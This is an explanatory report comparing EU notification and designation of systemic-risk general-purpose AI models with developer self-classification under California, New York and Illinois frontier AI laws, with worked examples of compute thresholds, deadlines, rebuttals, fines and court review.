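# Who decides which frontier AI models are regulated: EU notification and designation compared with developer self-classification under US state laws

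## What it means for a frontier AI law to cover a model, and who can decide it

The EU and US states differ on who decides whether a frontier AI law covers a model trained with an amount of computing close to the legal threshold. In the EU, the company must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which can reject the company's view and can also act without hearing from it. In California, the company decides alone, and no official has to check its decision unless the state attorney general investigates or sues. New York and Illinois will follow California's approach from January 2027, but will also require larger developers to enter themselves on a register.

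These laws concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT. Legislators did not want to burden every firm that trains a model, so each law applies only to some models and some developers. Coverage here means whether a law's duties apply to a given model or developer at all. In a coverage dispute, a developer and an authority disagree about whether the law applies. The developer denies that it owed, say, a published safety plan, whereas in an ordinary compliance dispute it accepts that it owed one and argues that its plan was good enough.

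When a frontier AI law covers a model, the company that develops it takes on legal duties. In the EU, the provider of a covered model (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, which are harms on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or the public at large. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. In California, New York and Illinois, the larger developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an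 autonomous cyberattack. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

### Training compute and the two thresholds

All four laws measure models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as the relevant law counts them. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters, and each adjustment takes operations, so the total grows with the size of the model and the amount of data.

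The EU set its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above that figure has "high impact capabilities" and so belongs to the category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The three states set their threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A computing cluster that sustained 10^19 operations a second would pass the EU threshold after about 11.6 days and the state threshold after about 116 days. If a company stopped its run after a month, at roughly 2.6 × 10^25 operations, its model would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall below the threshold in all three states.

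The two numbers also have different legal effects. In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, which stands unless the company shows otherwise. In the states, the threshold is part of a definition. A foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train is a frontier model, whatever its capabilities, and whoever trained it or began to train it is a frontier developer. Frontier developers with gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue, are large frontier developers and have heavier duties. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, developers who meet only the compute test owe a high-level transparency report, while those who also meet the revenue test must publish a framework. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model of 2 × 10^26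 operations would therefore be covered by California's law but not by its most demanding part.

The laws also count slightly different operations. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model produces. California's definition lists the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to make synthetic examples, the EU total is 1.1 × 10^26. A narrow reading of the California text counts only 9 × 10^25, just below the state's threshold of 10^26. A broader reading treats the synthetic data as part of the computing for the training run, which puts the model above the threshold. California's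 threshold is therefore exactly ten times the EU's, but the difference in computing between models that reach each one is only approximately tenfold.

### Why lawmakers count compute when they care about capability

In recital 111 of the AI Act, the EU's legislators reasoned that systemic risk comes from particularly high capabilities and that training compute was, when they wrote, "one of the relevant approximations" for those capabilities. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

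Training compute is attractive as a measure largely because developers can estimate it before a model is finished. Testers can examine what a model does only once it exists, and according to the same recital, people may understand its full range of abilities better after release. *Recital 112*, the next paragraph of the preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that training takes considerable planning, including the upfront allocation of computing resources, so a provider can know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold. Similarly, under the state definitions, a person who has begun to train a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it is already a frontier developer. Compute is also a single number, so two engineers with the same records should arrive at about the same total, but they might disagree over whether a model's performance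 on a set of biology questions amounts to a dangerous capability.

A fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate measure of capability over time, for two reasons. Better training methods let a company get the same capability from fewer operations, so the threshold gradually misses models it would once have caught. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year (a made-up rate, for illustration), a model trained with 10^25 operations would match an older one trained with 10^26 in a little over three years, because 2^3.3 is about 10. Cheaper and faster chips also bring 10^25 operations within reach of more companies, so the threshold starts to cover models that are no longer near the frontier. This matters especially in the EU, where recital 111 ties high-impact capabilities to those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises every time someone releases a better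 one.

The EU and California have different ways of updating which models their laws cover. Article 51 directs the European Commission to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when the state of the art requires it. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary rule that it adopts itself. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the AI Act, keeps the threshold at 10^25 operations. In California, the Department of Technology may offer guidance on changing the law's scope, but only the Legislature can change it. The bill's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Under the current law, a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train falls outside the California Act even if it outperforms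 every model the Act covers. The same model would exceed the EU threshold, and a model below that threshold could still come under the EU law by another route.

### Three ways of deciding coverage

To apply a statute's compute threshold, someone has to count the operations used to train a model, compare the total with the threshold and act on the result. Legislators have assigned this job in three ways.

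Under self-classification, the developer applies the legal test to itself and acts on the result, with no prior official decision. California uses this method, and New York mostly will too. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a "coverage memorandum" that records how they classified the model, what they assumed about computing, what their affiliates earned, how they are connected to New York and which exceptions they rely on. The memorandum stays in the company's files, and if the developer concludes that the law does not apply, officials will not ordinarily see it. The method is inexpensive and lets a company proceed without waiting for anyone, but outsiders cannot distinguish a mistaken or self-serving conclusion that the law does not apply from a correct one.

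Under a notification system, the company still makes the first calculation, but if it finds that its compute total is over the threshold, it must inform an authority, which can then check the figures, ask for more and keep a list. The authority learns which companies admit to being over the threshold. It learns much less about the others, since a company that puts its total at 9.8 × 10^24 sends no notice. The registers in New York and Illinois collect less information. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement, but the contents that the two legislatures prescribed cover the developer's identity, offices and ownership, not its compute total.

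Under designation, a public authority formally decides that a named model or company is covered, and the duties follow from that decision. The authority can act ex officio (on its own initiative), so it can cover a model even if the company never notifies it. It can also consider evidence beyond a single number, such as how many businesses use a model or what tools the model can operate. But officials have to find the model, gather evidence about something its developer understands far better than they do, and write reasons that will survive a challenge in court.

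The EU's regime combines all three. A provider has to measure its own model against the threshold. If the model meets it, or the provider learns that it will, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model anyway. Under *Article 52*, it may also designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. For these designations, the Commission weighs criteria in an annex to the Act and does not depend on the threshold. Recital 111 mentions the training data, the number of users and the model's level of autonomy among those criteria.

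In both the EU and the US states, most coverage decisions probably begin with an engineer or lawyer at the company adding up the computing operations used to train a model. "Designation" is fair shorthand for the EU system and "self-classification" for the American one, but the labels obscure this similarity. The regimes differ in what happens next, especially when that person gets it wrong.

### Five questions for every regime

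To compare the regimes beyond their labels, one can put the same five questions to each of them:

1. Who decides first? Whoever does so sets the starting point that everyone else has to displace, and a company that decides first and hears no objection can carry on as it likes.
2. When does the decision fall? It can come when a company plans a training run, before release, or years later in a lawsuit, perhaps after an accident. Duties such as risk assessment before release lose most of their value if the answer arrives after the release.
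3. Who must prove what? An EU provider over the threshold has to show that its model is an exception. A state attorney general who sues has to show that the developer crossed the line, and the best evidence of that is in the developer's own records.
4. Which duties apply while the dispute runs? Companies replace their leading models quickly. If a dispute suspends the duties, a company could lose the argument and still have sold the model, free of them, for most of its useful life.
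5. Who reviews the decision? The answer can be the same authority, a court, or nobody, and a court may look at the facts afresh or ask only whether the authority stayed within its powers.

A law that leaves the first decision to the company can still work tolerably well if the authority has a light burden of proof or can easily get the records. If the authority has to find the company and prove the compute count after the model's release, self-classification comes close to an honour system for any company that doesn't expect to be checked.

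### Which laws are in force, and from when

| Regime | Compute threshold | Duties begin | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable presumption) | 2 August 2025 | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 | In force |
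| New York, Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force; registration is open |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027; published frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Not yet in force |

The EU has two dates because its legislators gave providers a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine them. That year ended on schedule, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. California's date, given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), has also passed without a postponement.

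The amendments to New York's RAISE Act did not change its effective date of 1 January 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the amended version as bringing the compute and revenue thresholds into line with California's. The state has since opened its registration portal, and on 17 November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit to lead enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), published ten days later, still gives the January date.

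The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect at the beginning of 2027, when a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The Act doesn't require a published framework or yearly audit until 1 January 2028, a delay that summaries such as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* can obscure by mentioning the independent audits alongside the 2027 start date. Companies will therefore have to disclose that they consider themselves covered a year before they have to publish a framework.

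Congress could still disrupt the state laws' timetable. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and, as introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. The executive branch has also tried to limit state AI laws, but *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described states as legislating without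 a comprehensive federal law.

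## The EU duty to notify within two weeks, and the right to contest the presumption

Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act briefly set out how a provider notifies the Commission and how it can contest the presumption of systemic risk. Much of the detail comes from guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Several steps therefore rest on the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and a court could interpret it differently.

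### What triggers the duty

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it had not yet specified benchmarks for measuring those capabilities, so the compute presumption in Article 51(2) was the practical test.

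In the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify when its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a). Read literally, that includes any model with high-impact capabilities, even one trained below the compute threshold, with 6 × 10^24 operations. The Commission reads the duty more narrowly in its guidelines, which require notification only when a model passes the compute threshold or when a company heavily modifies someone else's high-impact model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modification generally counts if it uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original.

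This narrower reading leaves a gap, because the Commission also holds that the extra safety duties begin as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities, however much compute was used to train it. The efficient company would then have to meet the safety duties but not notify the Commission, which would have to find the model itself.

### When the two weeks begin

A provider must notify "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the requirement is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". Companies plan the computing for large training runs in advance, as recital 112 assumes, so they will nearly always know that a model will cross the threshold before it does.

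Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate all the compute it will use for a model before starting the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. If the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify. If it doesn't, the provider should keep tracking actual and expected use, even after release, because the Commission treats later versions from the same provider as the same model.

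Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9.2 × 10^24 operations and three months later plans further training that will use another 1.1 × 10^24. The total will be 1.03 × 10^25, so under the Commission's approach the two weeks start on the day the company knows that the extra training will take the model over the 10^25 threshold. The company could object that recital 111 counts computation meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", and that this model is already on sale. The Commission could answer that the new training comes before the deployment of the updated version. Article 52 does not settle which reading is correct.

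A company could also dispute what it means to "know". The Commission expects a notice if the provider can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold, which is a lower standard than knowing that it will. For example, a company might book enough chips for 1.3 × 10^25 operations but plan to stop at 7 × 10^24 if early results disappoint. It could truthfully say that it doesn't yet know whether the model will cross the threshold, but the Commission's standard probably requires a notice anyway, unless early stopping is more likely.

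The Commission's reading better fits the purpose of the duty, but the company's better fits the wording. Recital 112, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, presents early notice as a way for the AI Office to anticipate new models and start working with their providers. This is especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because safety measures are harder to apply after release. A notice sent after training ends leaves the AI Office little time for this work. But the legislators wrote "known" and "will be met", and a planned training run may not satisfy those words, because companies do shrink or abandon runs. A cautious company will notify anyway, because an unnecessary notice takes only a short filing, while a missing one can lead to a fine.

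### What the notice contains

Providers file through EU SEND, a secure platform for submitting confidential documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Act asks for the information necessary to demonstrate that the model has met the requirement. The Commission interprets this as two items:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25;
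- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked exact data.

A provider that accepts its classification can therefore send a very short notice, which need not cover what the model can do, who will use it or when it will go on sale. The description of the method also matters for models near the threshold, because the reported figure is rounded. A provider that estimates 1.04 × 10^25 operations would report 1.0 × 10^25, which appears to be exactly at the threshold, and the presumption applies only above it. The guidelines' annex explains which operations to count.

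### Arguing that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk

Article 52(2) lets the provider submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The provider must submit them with its notification. Because the notification can be due before training begins, the provider may have two weeks to make its case about a model it has not yet trained.

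The provider bears the burden of proof. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject the provider's arguments if they are insufficient and the provider can't show that the model presents no systemic risk. The model then remains classified as having systemic risk.

Article 52(2) is unclear about what a provider may argue. It applies to a model that "meets the condition" of having high-impact capabilities, so on a strict reading the provider accepts that its model has them. But Article 51(2) only presumes those capabilities from the total compute used in training, and a presumption that nobody could contest would be a rule. The Commission resolves this through the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. A model without those capabilities can't pose systemic risk, so the provider may contest either the capabilities or the risk.

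#### The model lacks high-impact capabilities

This will probably be the more useful argument, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. As leading models improve, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations becomes easier to distinguish from them. The guidelines treat the possible evidence as follows:

| Evidence | How the Commission treats it |
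|---|---|
| Benchmark results, actual or forecast | Providers should include whatever they have; forecasts can extrapolate from smaller models |
| Architecture, number of parameters and training examples, data curation, training techniques, types of input and output, expected tool use, context length (how much text the model can handle at once) | The Commission strongly advises providers to include anything that bears on capability |
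| How far the compute total exceeds 10^25 FLOP | The Commission takes the size of the excess into account |
| Safety measures, in place or planned | The Commission doesn't accept them as grounds for leaving the category |

The Commission asks whether a provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Article 52 doesn't use that word, although the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, uses it for a similar rebuttal. If the Commission applies it strictly, a provider with a reasonable but debatable case will lose. A provider could succeed if its model trails the leaders on every well-known benchmark, but probably not if the model trails on most and matches them on programming.

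The word "exceptionally" reflects the legislators' expectation that few models above 10^25 FLOP would fall outside the category. But if the most advanced models come to use a hundred times that amount, many providers just above the threshold will have a good case that their models don't belong in the category, and exceptions will become routine. Raising the threshold would spare those providers from arguing their cases individually.

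#### The model has the capabilities but poses no systemic risk

Under the FAQ, a provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk "for other reasons". The guidelines give no example of a reason that would succeed, and the Act's definition makes one hard to find. Systemic risk can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health or security, for example. A company that licenses a highly capable model to ten hospitals might show that its reach is small, but it would still have to address the foreseeable harm.

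The Commission does not accept safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons, as grounds for rebutting the presumption, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing. This position is sensible because if safeguards took a model out of the systemic-risk category, the provider would no longer have a duty under the Act to maintain them. However, Article 52(2) refers to the model's "specific characteristics", and a safeguard trained into the model is arguably one of them.

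Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to classify. It might count as a safeguard, or as evidence that the model never acquired a capability, since the Commission lists data curation among the facts relevant to capability. Even if it counts as evidence about capability, the provider of a model that lacks virology knowledge but matches the leading models in everything else would struggle to show that the model isn't among the most advanced.

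#### How the Commission decides

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision, hears its response and gives it access to the file. The final decision must give reasons. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision.

### Which duties apply while the Commission decides

Filing arguments against the presumption doesn't suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider's systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the compute threshold, according to the FAQ. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider, and the provider is still responsible for the duties it owed before then.

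Suppose the duties cost a provider €1 million a month, its model has 18 months of useful life after crossing the threshold, the Commission takes four months to decide, and preparing the arguments costs €300,000. Under the Commission's rule, the duties apply during the dispute, so a successful challenge saves only the remaining 14 months of compliance costs. A provider with a one-in-ten chance of success can expect to save €1.4 million, so filing is worthwhile, while a provider with no chance loses €300,000. If the duties were suspended during the dispute and never owed for that period, even a hopeless filing would save €4 million, and every provider would have reason to submit one.

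But the same rule also burdens providers whose challenges succeed. In this example, a company whose model plainly lags behind the leaders still pays €4 million for duties that the Commission then agrees were unnecessary, and a slower decision costs it more. Much of the work, such as risk assessment before release, comes early, so a late acceptance may save less than the monthly figure implies. A provider can reduce the loss by notifying at the planning stage and seeking a decision before the expensive work begins, but its evidence will then consist largely of forecasts.

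After the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, or if the provider learns that the Commission relied on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. A provider that relied on forecast benchmark scores could therefore lose its release from the presumption if the finished model performs much better than predicted. The Commission can also designate the model later under other criteria.

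The Commission's rule on acceptance is open to challenge because Article 52 doesn't specify when a successful argument takes effect. A provider could argue that it has proved its model never had high-impact capabilities, so it never owed the duties. The Commission could reply that a presumption applies until someone rebuts it, and that safety duties would mean little if providers could ignore them while waiting for a decision.

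A provider that fails to rebut the presumption has no express way to reopen the question. Article 52(5) allows a provider to request a reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated its model under Article 52(4). On the wording of the Act, a model that entered the category by crossing the threshold can remain there even after falling far behind its competitors.

The rules on acceptance and rejection discourage weak arguments from companies that come forward, but only detection and fines can discourage a company from staying silent. In the example, a silent company that escapes notice avoids the full €18 million. If its worldwide turnover is €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million. Considering only money, and assuming the maximum fine, staying silent is cheaper unless the company thinks it has at least a 30% chance of being caught.

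### A dated example

Suppose a company settles its plan for a new model on Monday 1 March 2027. It expects to use 1 × 10^24 operations to generate private synthetic data during March, 1.1 × 10^25 for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for later fine-tuning, a total of 1.4 × 10^25. Pre-training will start on 1 April on a cluster that sustains 2 × 10^18 operations a second.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Legal effect |
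|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The company estimates 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | The two weeks start to run |
| Friday 12 March | It notifies the Commission and argues that the model will lack high-impact capabilities | It meets the outer deadline; the arguments suspend nothing |
| Monday 15 March | Last day to notify | A company that has sent nothing is in breach from the next day |
| Sunday 23 May | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP | On the FAQ's wording, the systemic-risk duties begin |
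| Thursday 1 July | The company releases the model | It must already have assessed and reduced the risks |
| Friday 30 July | The Commission rejects the arguments | It confirms the duties from 23 May |
| Monday 11 October | Last day to challenge the rejection in court | The duties continue during the case |

The count starts on the day after the event, so a two-week period triggered on a Monday ends on a Monday. If the company had made its estimate on Saturday 6 March, the period would have ended on Saturday 20 March. Under *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), the EU's general law on time limits, a period that ends on a weekend or public holiday runs to the end of the next working day, here Monday 22 March. Because the Act also requires notice "without delay", a company that has its figures ready on the first day may not have the full two weeks.

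If the company ignored the duties while it waited, it would have been in breach for 68 days by the time the Commission rejected its arguments, and the model would have been on sale for 29 of them. If the Commission had instead accepted the arguments on 30 July, the duties would have ended that day, but on the Commission's reading the company would still have been bound by them from 23 May. A fine for those weeks would be legally possible but hard to justify, since the Act requires the Commission to consider the gravity of an infringement and to act proportionately.

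### Fines for failing to notify

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest and careful estimate that turns out too low should not lead to a fine. A company that never made an estimate, or stopped monitoring after its first one, would struggle to show that it took care.

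A provider that fails to notify must still meet the other duties. If the Commission designates the model, then under the guidelines the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, as if the provider had notified on time.

The Commission has been able to accept or reject companies' arguments against the presumption since the duty to notify began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. It expected companies that were already training models covered by the duty, or planning to, for later release to notify it within two weeks of the duty's start date. Companies that had put their models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

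The procedure for fines is more detailed than the one for contesting classification. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and sets rules on file access and limitation periods. It also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds a prima facie infringement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026. It applies to the Commission's model evaluations and to proceedings that may end in a fine, not to decisions on a provider's arguments under Article 52.

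### Challenging the Commission in court

The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company may therefore act on its own reading of a term such as "known", but it does so at its own risk, because the Commission will enforce the Act according to the guidelines. The guidelines constrain the Commission more than they do companies, because EU courts generally expect an authority to follow its published practice or give reasons for departing from it.

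The Act doesn't mention appeals against a rejection under Article 52(3), so the general rules of the EU treaties apply. The provider can ask the General Court, which hears companies' cases against the Commission at first instance, to annul the decision. The provider has two months from the day it receives the decision, plus a standard ten-day allowance for distance, which gives the 11 October deadline in the example. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

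The court can annul a rejection if the Commission misread the Act, got the facts wrong, or denied the provider a fair hearing. On complex technical judgements, EU courts usually intervene only if the Commission made a manifest error. A provider that disputes how the Commission weighed its benchmark scores therefore has a harder case than one that disputes whether safeguards can count at all. If the provider wins, the Commission has to decide again in line with the judgment.

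Going to court doesn't suspend the rejection. The company can ask for a temporary suspension, but it has to show that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm, and the cost of complying with a law rarely qualifies. Since these cases often last more than a year, the company could win after its model has lost most of its commercial value.

The Court of Justice reviews fines more closely. Article 101(5) gives it unlimited jurisdiction over them, so it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company fined for failing to notify the Commission can argue both that it had no duty to notify and that the fine is too high.

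### What is publicly known so far

As of early December 2026, no notification, rebuttal or decision on a rebuttal appears to be public. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that the AI Office has received information from providers and held technical discussions with them since 2025, but it doesn't identify any company that has notified or contested its classification. The filings' confidentiality helps explain this, but it also means that companies preparing arguments can't learn from published decisions how far behind the leading models theirs must be for a rebuttal to succeed.

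The AI Office has begun to use its power to demand information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office must therefore have had some idea which companies those were, whether from notifications or its own research. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which gives the date as 29 August, adds that more than 30 companies received requests because they had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal discussions. Those requests concerned a different duty, but they indicate that the AI Office is looking for companies that have stayed out of contact, which makes it riskier to withhold a notification.

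The European Commission's online edition of Article 51 still gave the same compute threshold in late November 2026. There is also no sign that the guidelines have been revised. In May 2026, the official download page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the July 2025 version.

The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines, and it changed them considerably before publishing them. The consultation draft suggested treating a model as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP, and the final text raised that figure to 10^23, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has since published six reports that bear on how the Act treats general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities,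 categorization, risk evaluation*. The reports could inform a revision, but the Commission has not announced one.

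## Designation by the European Commission on its own initiative

The Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the provider has not notified the Commission. Under Article 52, it has two legal bases for doing this. The basis it uses affects what it must prove, when the safety duties start and whether the provider can later ask it to reconsider.

### Two routes to designation

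Article 52(1) mainly sets out the duty to notify, but its last sentence lets the Commission designate a model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified". In its guidelines, the Commission reserves this power for cases where the provider broke the duty to notify. It ties that duty to training compute, so the typical case is a company that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations and did not notify the Commission. To designate that model, the Commission mostly has to establish how much compute the company used.

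Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Training compute is only one of those criteria, so the Commission can designate a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, even though on its own reading the provider had no duty to notify. The Commission then has to defend its judgement of how the model compares with others.

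| | Article 52(1), last sentence | Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model | Above 10^25 FLOP, and the provider sent no notice | Below 10^25 FLOP, but comparable to the leading models |
| What the Commission must show | The model met the condition and the provider failed to notify | Equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII |
| Start of the systemic-risk duties | When the model met the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
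| Fine for failing to notify | Possible | None, on the Commission's reading |
| Right to request reassessment | None in the Act | After six months |

Suppose one company's model passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 March 2027, and on the same day another company finishes an equally capable model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither contacts the Commission, which designates both models on 1 December. The first company has already had systemic-risk duties for nine months, and the Commission can fine it for neglecting them and for failing to notify. The second company's duties begin when it receives the decision, with no grace period, so it may be in breach on the first day if it has not already assessed the model's risks.

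The Commission also holds that a model enters the category as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. If the smaller model matched the leaders on 1 March while still below the threshold, its provider arguably owed the duties from that date, and the designation only confirmed this. But the Commission would struggle to fine the provider for the nine months before designation, because the Commission has to show intent or negligence and has not published the benchmark the provider needed to check whether its model qualified.

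### The Annex XIII criteria

Most of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concern how the provider built the model or what it can do, and the last two concern how many people and businesses use it.

| Criterion | How the Commission could measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The provider's documentation, or a direct count if the model is open | Small models can be very capable |
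| Quality or size of the training data | A count of tokens (the word fragments that models process); checks for duplicates and errors | Quality has no standard unit |
| Training compute, or its estimated cost, duration or energy use | Computing logs, invoices and electricity records | It repeats the measure that the model has already passed under |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | A comparison with the best models of each type | The state of the art changes separately for each type |
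| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Tests by the provider, the AI Office or outside experts | Results depend on the tests and on the tools that testers supply |
| Reach in the EU market | Business accounts; the Act presumes high impact from 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Customers who use the model through another company's service may not appear in the provider's records |
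| Number of registered end-users | The provider's account records | The Act sets no number, and people can run a downloaded model without registering |

Much of this information should already be documented. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on such things as parameters, training data, compute and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. However, providers of many free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. For exempt models, the Commission may have to reconstruct the figures, although it can also download and test the models.

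Annex XIII doesn't rank the criteria or specify how many a model must meet. Benchmarks will probably matter most, because designation depends on whether the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones, and parameter or token counts are indirect evidence of that.

It is unclear whether wide use alone can justify designating a model. Suppose 30,000 European businesses use an ordinary customer-service model that is two years behind the most advanced models. Article 51(1)(b) covers "capabilities or an impact", so the Commission could rely on impact. The provider could reply that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which its model lacks. The provider's argument seems stronger, because the extra duties address dangerous capabilities, which a model doesn't gain by being widely used. But accepting it would give the 10,000-user presumption less effect, which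 a court might want to avoid.

A pool of experts set up by the Joint Research Centre advised the AI Office on how to categorise general-purpose models and those with systemic risk, and the European Commission took account of that advice in its guidelines. The centre's six later studies cover models' capabilities, categorisation and risk evaluation. They could help officials choose tests and explain the choice in a decision, but they are research reports and do not bind the Commission or providers. Only a delegated act could give a particular benchmark score legal force. Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also adopt delegated acts to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. It does not appear to have done either by early December 2026.

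### Finding a model and testing it

Before the Commission can apply any criteria, it has to learn that a model exists and deserves attention. It can do its own research or receive tips. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and a separate channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models to report infringements. An employee might know that a model took far more compute than the company admits, while a business customer is more likely to notice that a supposedly modest model performs as well as the leading ones.

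Under Article 90, the scientific panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs the approval of a simple majority (31 members if all 60 vote) and must contain the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can start looking into a model with less support, because 20 members, or one third, can authorise a request that the Commission obtain information from a provider.

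Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete, identifiable risk. If the panel finds only that a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations performs as well as the leaders, its alert falls under the other ground, which the article omits. This has little practical effect, because the Commission can use the panel's evidence to designate the model on its own initiative. It isn't obliged to act on either kind of alert.

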